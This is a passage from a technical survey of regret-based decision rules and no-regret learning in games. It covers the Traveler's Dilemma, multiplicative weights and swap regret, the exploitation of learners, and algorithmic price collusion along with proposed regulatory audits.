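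Claims fall as the bonus rises. In experiments by Capra and colleagues (1999), which Halpern and Pass cite in support of their rule, people facing a small bonus claimed high amounts and kept doing so when they repeated the game. With a large bonus, they started much lower and moved to the equilibrium within a few rounds.

Umbhauer (2019), in *Traveler's dilemma*, found the same pattern without repetition among 218 students:

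| Bonus | Iterated regret predicts | Median claim | Mean claim | Claimed exactly 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 87 | 78 | 2.8% |
| 35 | 31 | 35 | 41 | 10.1% |

The medians were close to the predictions, but the claims were widely spread. With the bonus at 5, the most common claim was 100, which more than a quarter of the students made. With the bonus at 35, no more than about one student in nine made the same claim. Students who claimed 2 explained that it was the only claim guaranteed to pay at least what they asked for, which is a maximin argument for the equilibrium strategy.

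### Regret or an even spread of belief?

A claim of 97 did best in the contest because it was the best reply to the claims that entrants happened to submit. Its success is little evidence of how anyone chose it, and entrants could have arrived at high claims without trying to minimise regret.

One of those ways is ordinary expected-utility maximisation by someone with no idea what the other traveller will do, who treats all 99 claims as equally likely. Suppose this traveller considers raising a claim from *m* to *m* + 1. Against lower claims, nothing changes. Against a claim of exactly *m*, the traveller loses *p*, since a tie at *m* turns into a payoff of *m* − *p*. Against *m* + 1, a payoff of *m* + *p* turns into a tie at *m* + 1, a change of 1 − *p*. Against each of the 99 − *m* higher claims, the traveller gains a dollar. Adding these up gives

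$$-p+(1-p)+(99-m)=100-m-2p$$

and dividing by 99 gives the expected gain. Raising the claim pays while *m* is below 100 − 2*p* and makes no difference at that point, so the traveller chooses 100 − 2*p* or 101 − 2*p*. With a bonus of 2, that means 96 or 97. Iterated regret picks one of the same two claims, and both predictions fall by two dollars for each extra dollar of bonus. The data therefore can't single out regret.

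Iterated regret minimisation and a uniform belief also give matching results in other games that Halpern and Pass offer as successes. When two firms choose whole-dollar prices from 0 to 200 and the cheaper one serves all the customers, both methods lead to a price of 100. When two people each demand a share of 100 and get nothing if their demands total more than 100, the first round of regret minimisation leaves 50 and 51, which are also the two best demands under a uniform belief.

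In economists' level-k models of reasoning, a level-1 player best-responds to an opponent who chooses at random. García-Pola (2020), in *Do people minimize regret in strategic situations?*, found that level-1 and minimax regret predict the same behaviour in surprisingly many of the games used in experiments. García-Pola worked out when this happens and designed games in which the two predictions differ. García-Pola's experiment with these games is the most direct test of minimax regret on people, and neither it nor a reanalysis of data from 2006 found anyone who systematically minimised regret.

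The level-1 model also has trouble explaining play in the Traveler's Dilemma. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied each player's bonus separately. The effect of changing both bonuses came entirely from the player's own bonus, as either rule would predict. But when a player's own bonus was low, raising the other player's bonus lowered the player's claims. Neither rule predicts this. A uniform belief about the other player's claim doesn't depend on that player's payoffs. Iterated regret gives the same claim as before, because a player with a small bonus gets the same payoff from all their remaining claims against the extra low claims the other player might now make. People seem to have predicted how an opponent with more to gain from undercutting would act.

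Umbhauer's students also responded to information that did not change the payoffs. When they played again knowing that the luggage was worth 70 dollars, with the bonus at 5, nearly half claimed 64, 65, 69 or 70. A rule based only on the payoffs cannot explain this change. An expected-utility maximiser could make it after revising its beliefs about the other traveller. So could a regret minimiser that considered only some of the other's claims possible, which Halpern and Pass allow in an extension of their model, but much of the explanation then comes from its beliefs. People also differ in their initial beliefs and in how far they reason. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) reports evidence of the latter from an experiment with David Freeman that varied the range of claims and the bonus.

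### The beliefs behind the second round

The agent makes no assumptions about its opponent in the first round, but in the second it assumes that the opponent minimises regret. Halpern and Pass explain this change by giving the agent beliefs ranked by priority. Its main belief is that the other player may do anything. It gives a tiny probability to the other player being a regret minimiser, and a far smaller one to the other player being a regret minimiser who also expects to face one. Each belief only breaks ties left by the one before it. Halpern and Pass prove that agents with such beliefs choose exactly the strategies that survive repeated rounds.

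The second belief can't be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. If a traveller knew that the other would claim 97, the reply with no regret would be 96. Knowing only that the other will claim between 96 and 100 is also not enough to favour 97. The second round measures regret only against the claims that survived the first, which excludes 95, the best reply to 96. If 95 is included, the largest regret of claiming 97 rises from 2 to 3, which ties it with the other four claims again.

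Iterating can also leave players worse off. Halpern and Pass describe a game in which two players who both choose action *k* get *k* each, a player whose action is exactly one higher than the other's loses 2, and all other payoffs are zero. With twenty actions, the first round removes only action 20, the second removes only action 19, and so on until only action 1 remains. The players then get 1 each, when they could have had 20 each. This is the worst of the game's twenty pure equilibria in which their choices match.

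### Equilibria between regret minimisers

In the games so far, an agent knows nothing about the other's strategy. Two kinds of minimax-regret equilibrium put some of that knowledge back.

In *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, Hyafil and Boutilier (2004) consider software agents that trade or negotiate for people whose preferences are only partly known. Each agent knows which preferences, or "types", the others might have but has no probabilities for them. A strategy specifies what an agent does for each type it might be. In equilibrium, each agent's strategy minimises its largest regret over the others' possible types, given the others' strategies. Hyafil and Boutilier prove that every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium if agents can randomise.

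Under this definition, allowing players to randomise can remove a cooperative equilibrium. Suppose some hunters can't eat venison and always hunt hare, and nobody knows how common they are. If hunters can't randomise, all the ordinary hunters hunting stag is an equilibrium, since the largest possible regret is 3 for stag and 7 for hare. If they can randomise, this is no longer an equilibrium, because the best reply to ordinary partners who always hunt stag is to hunt it with probability 0.7. Ordinary partners who hunt stag only 70 per cent of the time reduce the largest possible regret from hunting hare, so the best reply to them is about 0.57. Further replies fall to 0.475, 0.37, 0.19 and then zero, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to hunt hare.

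In Renou and Schlag's version of minimax regret, each player believes that the others will play their equilibrium strategies with probability 1 − ε and could do anything with probability ε. Setting ε to 0 gives Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives plain minimax regret. In the Stag Hunt, both hunting stag remains an equilibrium until ε passes 0.7, while both hunting hare stops being one at 0.3. Even a small ε can change behaviour a lot. If two firms with no costs compete for a customer who will pay up to 1, the Nash price is 0, and a maximin version of the same equilibrium also gives 0. With ε at 0.1, regret-minimising firms charge about 0.26 on average, because a firm that charged almost nothing would regret it if its rival had been going to charge far more.

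Renou and Schlag also show that each player in such an equilibrium acts as if it held a single probability estimate, the one that makes its regret largest, and played a best reply to it. An observer who sees only the choices could mistake the player for an expected-utility maximiser with odd beliefs.

### Options that change the choice without being chosen

If the hunter also has a third action, a trap that pays 0 against stag and 8 against hare, the best payoff against hare rises from 3 to 8, so every regret in that column has to be recalculated.

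| Own action | Regret if the partner hunts stag | Regret if the partner hunts hare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Hare | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Trap | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the trap available, a hunter who must pick a single action chooses hare instead of stag. The hunter never uses the trap, which has the largest regret of the three actions, but adding it still changes the choice, an effect called menu dependence. An expected-utility maximiser might take the trap, but its ranking of stag and hare would not change. With a uniform belief, it would still hunt stag, because the three actions average 5, 3 and 4. Minimax regret and level-1 play therefore choose different actions once the trap is added, whereas they choose the same one in the original game.

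Anyone who can add to an agent's options can exploit this. A rival who wanted the stag left alone could offer the hunter a job that pays 8 only if the partner hunts hare, and would never have to pay. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, raise the same worry about public planners who use minimax regret to choose between firms' projects. A firm could submit a project with no hope of winning to tip the decision towards another of its own. If the hunter can randomise, the best mixture chooses stag with probability 5/9 and the job with probability 4/9, so the rival would sometimes have to pay.

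Minimax regret can also give an agent cyclic preferences when it chooses between pairs of options, as Anderson and Zachary note. Suppose three actions pay (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) against an opponent's three possible moves. Offered the first two, the agent picks the second, because its largest regret is 1 rather than 2. It likewise picks the third over the second and the first over the third. An opponent who controlled which pair the agent saw could charge it a small fee for each swap and return it to its original action.

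Adding an option can change the minimax-regret choice only if the new option is the best reply to something the other player might do. For example, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization*, show that an option does not affect any regret if some other option always does at least as well and sometimes better. Accordingly, axioms for minimax regret require only that adding options that are never best does not change the choice.

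Renou and Schlag say they do not find menu dependence disturbing, and cite experiments in which people's choices between two options depend on what else is available. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a description of people, although García-Pola's results count against that description. It does not give a designer a reason to accept menu dependence in an agent that will receive offers from strangers.

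Their comparison with maximin is a better argument. Maximin avoids menu dependence but can let a trivial difference decide the choice. In one of their examples, with the numbers filled in, option *f* pays 0, 100 and 49.5 in three possible states, and option *g* pays 0.01, 1 and 50 in the same states. Maximin selects *g* because its worst payoff is 0.01 higher. Minimax regret selects *f*, whose largest regret is 0.5, compared with 99 for *g*.

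Anderson and Zachary tested whether this advantage holds on average. They drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Choosing by the worst case gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. An expected-utility maximiser who knew that the scenarios were equally likely would average 0.325. In this small test, minimax regret therefore achieved most of the maximiser's improvement over worst-case choice without using the probabilities.

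## Learning without regret in repeated games

A no-regret learner that meets the same opponent many times looks back at how well each of its actions would have done and shifts towards the ones that would have worked better. Morrill (2022), in *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, treats low regret as a form of rationality based on the learner's own experience.

### External regret and swap regret

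Let *a<sub>t</sub>* and *b<sub>t</sub>* be the actions that the agent and its opponent take in round *t*. After *T* rounds, the agent's external regret, its total shortfall from the best fixed action, is

$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)$$

For a no-regret learner, the expected value of *R<sub>T</sub>*/*T* goes to zero whatever the opponent does. Swap regret is stricter, because it lets hindsight correct each action separately. If *f* is any function that names a replacement for every action, the swap regret is

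$$S_T=\max_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(f(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big]$$

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because the replacements it allows include replacing every action with the same one. The distinction hardly matters for an agent with only two actions. Besides the two fixed replacements, such an agent can only exchange the two actions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) points out that the gain from this exchange is the sum of the gains from the two fixed replacements, so if those gains vanish, swap regret does too.

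A no-regret learner has to randomise. If an opponent can predict the agent's next action, it may be able to make that action yield 0 and every other action yield 1. The agent then gets 0 in every round, while at least one fixed action would have yielded 1 in at least half the rounds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, uses this argument to show that every deterministic learning algorithm fails in the worst case.

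### Multiplicative weights

The best-known no-regret algorithm, multiplicative weights, works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out what each action would have paid against the opponent's move, and multiply its weight by *e* to the power of *η* times that payoff.
4. Go back to step 2.

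The learning rate *η* sets how fast the agent reacts. If *U<sub>t</sub>(a)* is the total that action *a* would have earned over the first *t* rounds, the agent plays *a* in the next round with probability

$$\frac{e^{\eta U_t(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\eta U_t(a')}}$$

Since defection always pays 1 more than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its total is ahead by exactly *t* after *t* rounds, and the probability of cooperating is

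$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\eta t}}$$

With *η* at 0.1, the probability of cooperating falls from 50 per cent at the start to 27 per cent after 10 rounds and 0.7 per cent after 50. Two such learners end up both defecting and earn 1 point each per round. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, note that the same happens with any no-regret algorithm.

The same learners can do well in the Stag Hunt. If both start with a 50 per cent chance of hunting stag, hunting stag would yield 5 on average and hunting hare 3, so both drift towards stag and eventually get 10 each. If both start with a 20 per cent chance, hunting stag would yield only 2 on average, and both drift towards hare.

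Hartline proves that, with a suitable learning rate, an equivalent version of the algorithm has an average regret of at most

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}$$

where *k* is the number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and *h*. For the Prisoner's Dilemma over 10,000 rounds, that is 0.05 points per round. The learning rate has to be lower in longer games, since a fast learner overreacts to noise.

An agent may see only the payoff of the action it took. A variant called EXP3 estimates the payoffs of all the actions by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action and recording zero for the others. These estimates are correct on average. To keep them from becoming very large, the agent sometimes picks an action uniformly at random.

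Kolumbus and colleagues show that no-regret learners can learn to cooperate when the people who deploy them set up side payments between the agents. With the payoffs used here, if one agent pays the other 1.1 points each time the other cooperates, the other does better by cooperating whatever the payer does. It therefore learns to cooperate, while the payer defects. The payer averages 1.9 and the cooperator 1.1, whereas each would have got 1 without the payments.

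### Where average play ends up

If every player's average external regret goes to zero, the shares of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are the joint distributions in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. If every player's average swap regret goes to zero, the shares approach the smaller set of correlated equilibria, in which a player who is told the action drawn for it would not gain by switching to another.

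Hartline's proof uses a mediator who picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat what it did in that round. A player gains by ignoring the mediator and always playing *a* exactly when it has positive external regret towards *a*, and by replacing one recommendation with another exactly when it has positive swap regret.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sets contain only mutual defection. In a zero-sum game, every coarse correlated equilibrium gives each player its security level (the payoff that maximin guarantees) on average. In any game, a no-regret learner gets at least its security level in the long run without having to play maximin, because some fixed action always does at least that well against the opponent's past play.

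In other games the sets can be large. In Chicken they include taking turns to go straight, as if at a traffic light, which gives each driver an average of 3 instead of the 8/3 from the mixed equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt they include every mixture of the outcome where both players hunt stag and the one where both hunt hare, so the average payoff can be anything from 3 to 10.

Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show that a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6. If the players spend half the rounds on scissors against paper and the other half on paper against scissors, each averages 0. Always playing rock would also average 0, and always playing paper or scissors would average less, so neither player has external regret and the play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because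 each player loses every round in which it chooses paper and would have won those rounds with rock.

The same game shows why the theorems concern averages and not the last round. Suppose the players start from rock against scissors and take turns switching to the best reply. They cycle through the six combinations that are not ties. Over time, each combination's share of the rounds approaches one sixth, which is a correlated equilibrium, even though the players keep switching. Each player averages 0, compared with −2 in the only Nash equilibrium, where both choose at random.

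### What a shared rule predicts

The theorems require only that each agent's regret vanishes. The agents can have different payoffs and use different algorithms. An observer who knows the payoffs and that the agents are no-regret learners can therefore rule out some long-run outcomes without knowing their algorithms. How much the observer can rule out depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains, while in the Stag Hunt, the best equilibrium, the worst equilibrium and any mixture of the two all remain possible.

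The assumption can also help an observer who doesn't know the payoffs. Hartline describes a method by Nekipelov and colleagues (2015) for working out what bidders in repeated auctions think an item is worth. Suppose a bidder wins 40 per cent of auctions and pays 0.12 per auction on average. A higher bid would have won 60 per cent and cost 0.26, and a lower one would have won 20 per cent and cost 0.04. If the bidder doesn't regret passing up the higher bid, its value *v* satisfies

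$$0.4v-0.12\ge0.6v-0.26$$

so *v* is at most 0.7. The same comparison with the lower bid puts *v* at 0.4 or more. If the bidder might have an average regret of up to 0.02, the range widens to between 0.3 and 0.8.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to advertisers on Bing. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) summarises the finding as largely consistent with no-regret learning, meaning that for most bidders some value exists under which their bids have low regret. The test is lenient because the analyst chooses the value that gives each bidder the lowest regret.

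### Exploiting a learner

An opponent that knows it faces a no-regret learner can choose its strategy accordingly. The natural benchmark for its payoff is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and letting the other player best respond. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by another action or mixture of actions. The opponent plays almost exactly the strategy it would have committed to and waits for the learner to find the best reply.

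The opponent can sometimes do better. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based, Braverman and colleagues' term for algorithms that almost never choose an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. Deng and colleagues exploit this in the following game, where 0.1 replaces a small parameter. The opponent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
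|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 against any reply. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

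Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. These are the totals that each of the learner's actions would have earned:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

A mean-based learner plays Left until about round 550 and then Right until close to the end, because Middle's cumulative payoff takes all 500 rounds of Bottom to recover. The opponent earns 2 in each of about 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round overall. The learner earns 0 in total and has no external regret, because no fixed action would have earned more. Its swap regret is about 450, because playing Middle instead of Right would have earned it 1 more in each round it chose Right.

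This doesn't work against a no-swap-regret learner. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build one by running a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action. Each copy weights each round by how likely the agent was to take that copy's action. The copy for Right would have given little weight to the 500 rounds of Top, so it would soon learn that Middle has a higher payoff against Bottom. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a constant-sum game.

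Capping the opponent's payoff at its Stackelberg value does little to protect the learner in Chicken, where that value is 4. An opponent that always drives straight teaches any no-regret learner to swerve, and the learner gets 2, the same as a maximin driver gets against a best responder. The opponent can also stay above the cap for a long time. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner loses only a small amount *ε* by choosing the action the opponent wants, so an average regret of *r* can be worth *r*/*ε* to the opponent. If *ε* is 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 lets the opponent get half a point per round more than its Stackelberg value.

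Braverman and colleagues found the same weakness in markets. In their example, a buyer's value for an item is 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price earns the seller 300. If the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1, it earns 400. A mean-based buyer that keeps a separate record for each value goes on buying at a given value while its total payoff from buying at that value is positive. Its losses cancel its gains from the free items at round 800 when the value is 1/4, and only at the end when the value is 1/2. By offering more bids and timing the prices carefully, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's total value of 600. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extended this result to several buyers.

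Buyers can protect themselves by also having no regret relative to how they would have bid with a lower value. The seller then earns no more than it would from the best fixed price. Hartline notes that ordinary no-swap-regret learning is not enough in games like this, where a player's private information changes from round to round.

Exploitation can be hard to plan in large games. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner, even if it knows the learner's exact rule. This is a worst-case result, and a profitable plan can be simple, as in the 2×3 game. An opponent may also not know the learner's payoffs, in which case it can sometimes find the best commitment in fewer rounds against a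 no-swap-regret learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which this takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner but only polynomially many against a no-swap-regret one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that an opponent facing two or more learners can even get less than its Stackelberg value.

### What the opponent would have done instead

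External and swap regret both compare the agent's payoff with what other actions would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. But an opponent that reacts to the agent would have made different moves if the agent had taken those other actions.

Suppose an agent plays a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. If the agent always cooperates, it gets 200 points. Its external regret is 100, because defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 300. But if it had actually defected throughout, tit-for-tat would have defected too from the second round on, and the agent would have got 3 points once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, or 102 in total. Each cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point in the current round and raises it by 2 in the next. External regret includes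 only the loss, so a no-regret learner learns to defect against tit-for-tat and loses almost half the points it could have had.

Policy regret corrects for this by replaying the opponent's reactions:

$$P_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\dots,a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

The payoff *u<sub>t</sub>* now depends on the agent's earlier actions, because the opponent responds to them. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that cooperates in *c* of the 100 rounds has an external regret of *c* and a policy regret of about 100 − *c*, so it can't make both small. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that, against some reactive opponents, any play with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other.

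They also proved that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to the last few rounds, as multiplicative weights does. Both players then have low policy regret too, but this doesn't make them cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a multiplicative-weights learner's probability of cooperating falls at the same rate whatever its opponent does, so the opponent has no reason to regret defecting.

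### Learning against opponents that react

Policy regret still compares the agent only with fixed actions, and tit-for-tat is not a fixed action. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, compare it with strategies that can themselves respond to the history. Let *J<sub>T</sub>* be the agent's expected total payoff when it follows strategy *π* and its opponent follows *σ*. Their measure, repeated policy regret, is

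$$\max_{\hat\pi}J_T(\hat\pi,\sigma)-J_T(\pi,\sigma)$$

Two tit-for-tat players do well by this standard. Each could gain only by defecting in the final round, so with the payoffs used here each has a regret of 1, however long the game lasts.

Liu and colleagues show that no learner can keep this regret low without restrictions on both the benchmark and the opponent. Suppose the game is guessing which side of a coin the opponent will show, and the benchmark strategy can change freely from round to round. If the opponent always shows the side that the learner is less likely to guess, the learner is wrong at least half the time, while the benchmark is right every time. A fixed benchmark strategy with perfect memory does just as well, because it can work out the round number from the length of the history and vary its guess accordingly.

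Liu and colleagues construct an opponent with a perfect memory that responds only to the learner's first move, by either cooperating or defecting for the rest of the game. Some versions of this opponent reward initial cooperation and others reward initial defection, and the learner can't tell which version it faces before it moves. For any learner, at least one version leads to permanent defection at least half the time.

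Liu and colleagues give algorithms that work when older rounds have less influence on opponents' actions. One minimises a simpler, local measure of regret, in which the benchmark departs from the agent's strategy in one round at a time. In a two-player game, its guarantee requires that nothing in the history changes the opponent's probability of any action by more than a factor of 8/7. With two actions, each probability can shift by at most 1/15. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates would then lose 1 point and gain back at most 0.13 in the next round, and the permitted influence of older rounds shrinks quickly. The guarantee therefore covers only opponents against which defecting is better anyway.

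Another algorithm allows stronger reactions. It requires players to have limited memory and to give every action some minimum probability, and it requires the opponent to change strategy slowly. A tit-for-tat player that makes a mistake one time in twenty meets these conditions, and cooperating with it is worthwhile. However, the algorithm's updates use the opponent's whole strategy, including what it would have done after histories that never occurred. An agent that sees only its opponent's moves doesn't have that information.

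Liu and colleagues tested the local measure in a Stag Hunt where stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than two thirds of the time. Across 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, they found that minimising the measure led pairs to the better equilibrium more often. This is an easier test than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players hunting stag is already an equilibrium of a single round. Liu and colleagues also prove that if all players keep their repeated policy regret low under these conditions, repeating their strategies gives an approximate equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game that holds after any history. Permanent mutual defection is also such an equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so two agents can meet even this standard without ever cooperating.

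## When pricing algorithms end up with high prices

Price competition between two sellers is the best-studied test of how a learning rule affects the outcome when payoffs stay the same. Researchers have tested many kinds of learning algorithms in the same simulated markets. Some pairs end up near the price economists expect from competition, and others near the price a monopolist would charge.

### The pricing game

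In the simplest Bertrand game, two sellers of an identical good each post a price, and every customer buys from the cheaper one. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the customers. Suppose prices run from 1 to 100 cents and the good costs nothing to make. If both charge 100, each earns an average of 50 cents per customer, and either could earn 99 by charging a cent less. Undercutting keeps raising a seller's profit until both charge 2 cents. Each then earns 1 cent per customer, and cutting the price to 1 would earn the same. No Nash equilibrium has a price above 2 cents. Economists call the equilibrium price the competitive price and the price that maximises joint profit, here 100 cents, the monopoly price.

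Most experiments use a gentler version called logit demand, in which the dearer seller keeps some customers. Seller *i*'s share is

$$Q_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\mu(p_i-p_j)}+e^{\mu(p_i+a_0-a)}}$$

where *a* is the quality of the goods, *a*<sub>0</sub> is the appeal of buying nothing and *μ* is how strongly customers react to price. With the usual settings (*a* = 2, *a*<sub>0</sub> = 0, *μ* = 4 and a unit cost of 1), the competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. Each seller earns 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

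Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran two Q-learning algorithms in this market. For each pair of previous prices, a Q-learner estimates the immediate and discounted future profit from each price it could charge next. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the two algorithms typically captured about 70 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Each seller earned about 0.30. If one algorithm cut its price, the other did too, and both then slowly raised their prices again.

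*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a detailed re-examination by den Boer and colleagues, who found too little evidence that such algorithms systematically learn to collude. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, where prices rose substantially after both firms in a local duopoly switched to algorithmic pricing.

### Learners that avoid dominated prices

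Nisan and Zerah ran two standard no-regret algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, in the same market, with 15 possible prices and a million rounds. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and picks the action with the highest result. Both algorithms settled at the competitive price.

The no-regret property alone can't explain this, because Nisan and Zerah also prove that coarse correlated equilibria exist at arbitrarily high prices. Their proof uses a market in which everyone buys from one of the two sellers, production is free, *μ* is 1 and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in ten rounds out of eleven and 100 in the eleventh. Each earns 5 in each low-price round and 50 in the high-price round, an average of 9.1. Always charging 8 would win most customers in the low-price rounds but earn only 8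 in the high-price round, for an average of 7.1. Always charging 95 would sell almost nothing in the low-price rounds and average 8.6. No fixed price averages more than 9.1, so neither seller has external regret. Both do have swap regret, because charging 8 whenever they charged 10 would have earned either seller about 7 in each of those rounds instead of 5.

Nisan and Zerah therefore looked for a different property that would rule out high prices. Action *a′* almost always beats action *a* up to round *t* if *a* did at least as well in no more than a small fraction *δ* of the rounds:

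$$\big|\{s\le t:\;u(a,b_s)\ge u(a',b_s)\}\big|\le\delta t$$

A learner is domination-avoiding if it almost never plays an action with such a record. More precisely, for any opponent and any *ε* above zero, there must be some *δ* for which the learner plays such actions in at most a fraction *ε* of rounds in the long run. The class includes all mean-based learners, all no-swap-regret learners, and multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate, which isn't mean-based.

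The proof that these learners can't collude works by repeated elimination. Suppose 1.925 is the highest price available in the usual logit market. Charging 1.80 earns more than charging 1.925 whatever the rival charges. For example, it earns 0.389 rather than 0.337 if the rival charges 1.925, and 0.155 rather than 0.118 if the rival charges 1.473. The price of 1.925 soon has a record of earning less, so both learners drop it. The highest remaining price then starts to earn less than a lower one, so they drop that too, and a similar process removes prices that are too low. Only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price survive.

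This argument does not apply to Q-learners, because they also count future profit. A Q-learner can reject a profitable price cut after learning that cuts lead to a period of low prices. Memory alone is not enough to make a learner an exception, since Nisan and Zerah show that a domination-avoiding learner remains domination-avoiding if it keeps a separate record for each of finitely many situations. Some Q-learners reach high prices even without a record of past prices, because their payoff estimates are wrong when the rival is also learning.

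The theorem concerns the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) matched seven standard learners against each other in the winner-takes-all market. Pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle near the competitive price, which is 68 years for a shop that changes its price every hour. Pairs that also used the rival's price settled within 10,000 periods. UCB, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its payoff, was still pricing near the ceiling after ten million periods against a copy of itself.

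### High prices without threats

Economists usually call high prices collusion only when sellers sustain them by punishing anyone who undercuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can rise without any punishment. This can happen when one seller deploys a no-regret learner and the other then chooses its pricing to maximise profit against it.

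Even a crude pricing rule can keep prices high when the other seller is a learner. In the winner-takes-all market with a monopoly price of 1, suppose the second seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each round. A learner that charges *p* sells with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, so it learns to charge 1/2 and earns 1/4. The second seller sells whenever its price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. Customers therefore pay 3/8 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

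The second seller can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Suppose it exceeds any price *p* between *c* and 1 with probability *c*/*p*, and charges exactly 1 with probability *c*. The learner then earns *c* at every price from *c* to just below 1, and a tiny adjustment makes it settle just below 1. The second seller makes the sale unless it charges 1, and earns

$$\int_c^1 p\cdot\frac{c}{p^2}\,dp=c\ln\frac1c$$

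This is largest when *c* is 1/*e*, and each seller then earns about 0.37. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, which matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

The second seller never reacts to the learner, so it makes no threats. If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one that uses threats. This follows from the general limit on exploiting such learners. But the result depends on which algorithms are paired, since Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that two mean-based no-regret learners end up at competitive prices in this market.

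### A legal test based on regret

American courts generally require an express agreement to find sellers liable for collusion, so two algorithms that never communicate can legally keep prices high. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing each seller's data instead. A seller passes if its swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, is low for some plausible production cost. If all sellers pass, play is close to a correlated equilibrium, which they count as competitive.

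Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extend the audit to sellers that never use some prices. It works as follows:

1. Record the price, the sales and the probability of each price in every round.
2. Estimate what the seller's other prices would have sold, in the same way that EXP3 estimates the payoffs of actions it did not take.
3. For a price that had no chance of being chosen, assume the same sales as at the nearest lower price that did, or full sales if there was none.
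4. Find the most profitable replacement for each price and add up the gains.
5. Repeat this for every plausible cost, keep the lowest total, add a margin for error and compare the result with a threshold.

The audit needs a lot of data. With ten prices up to 1, a regret threshold of 0.05, 95 per cent confidence and every price used at least 5 per cent of the time, the formula gives about 290 million rounds as sufficient. Fewer might be enough, but the method suits busy online markets better than petrol stations.

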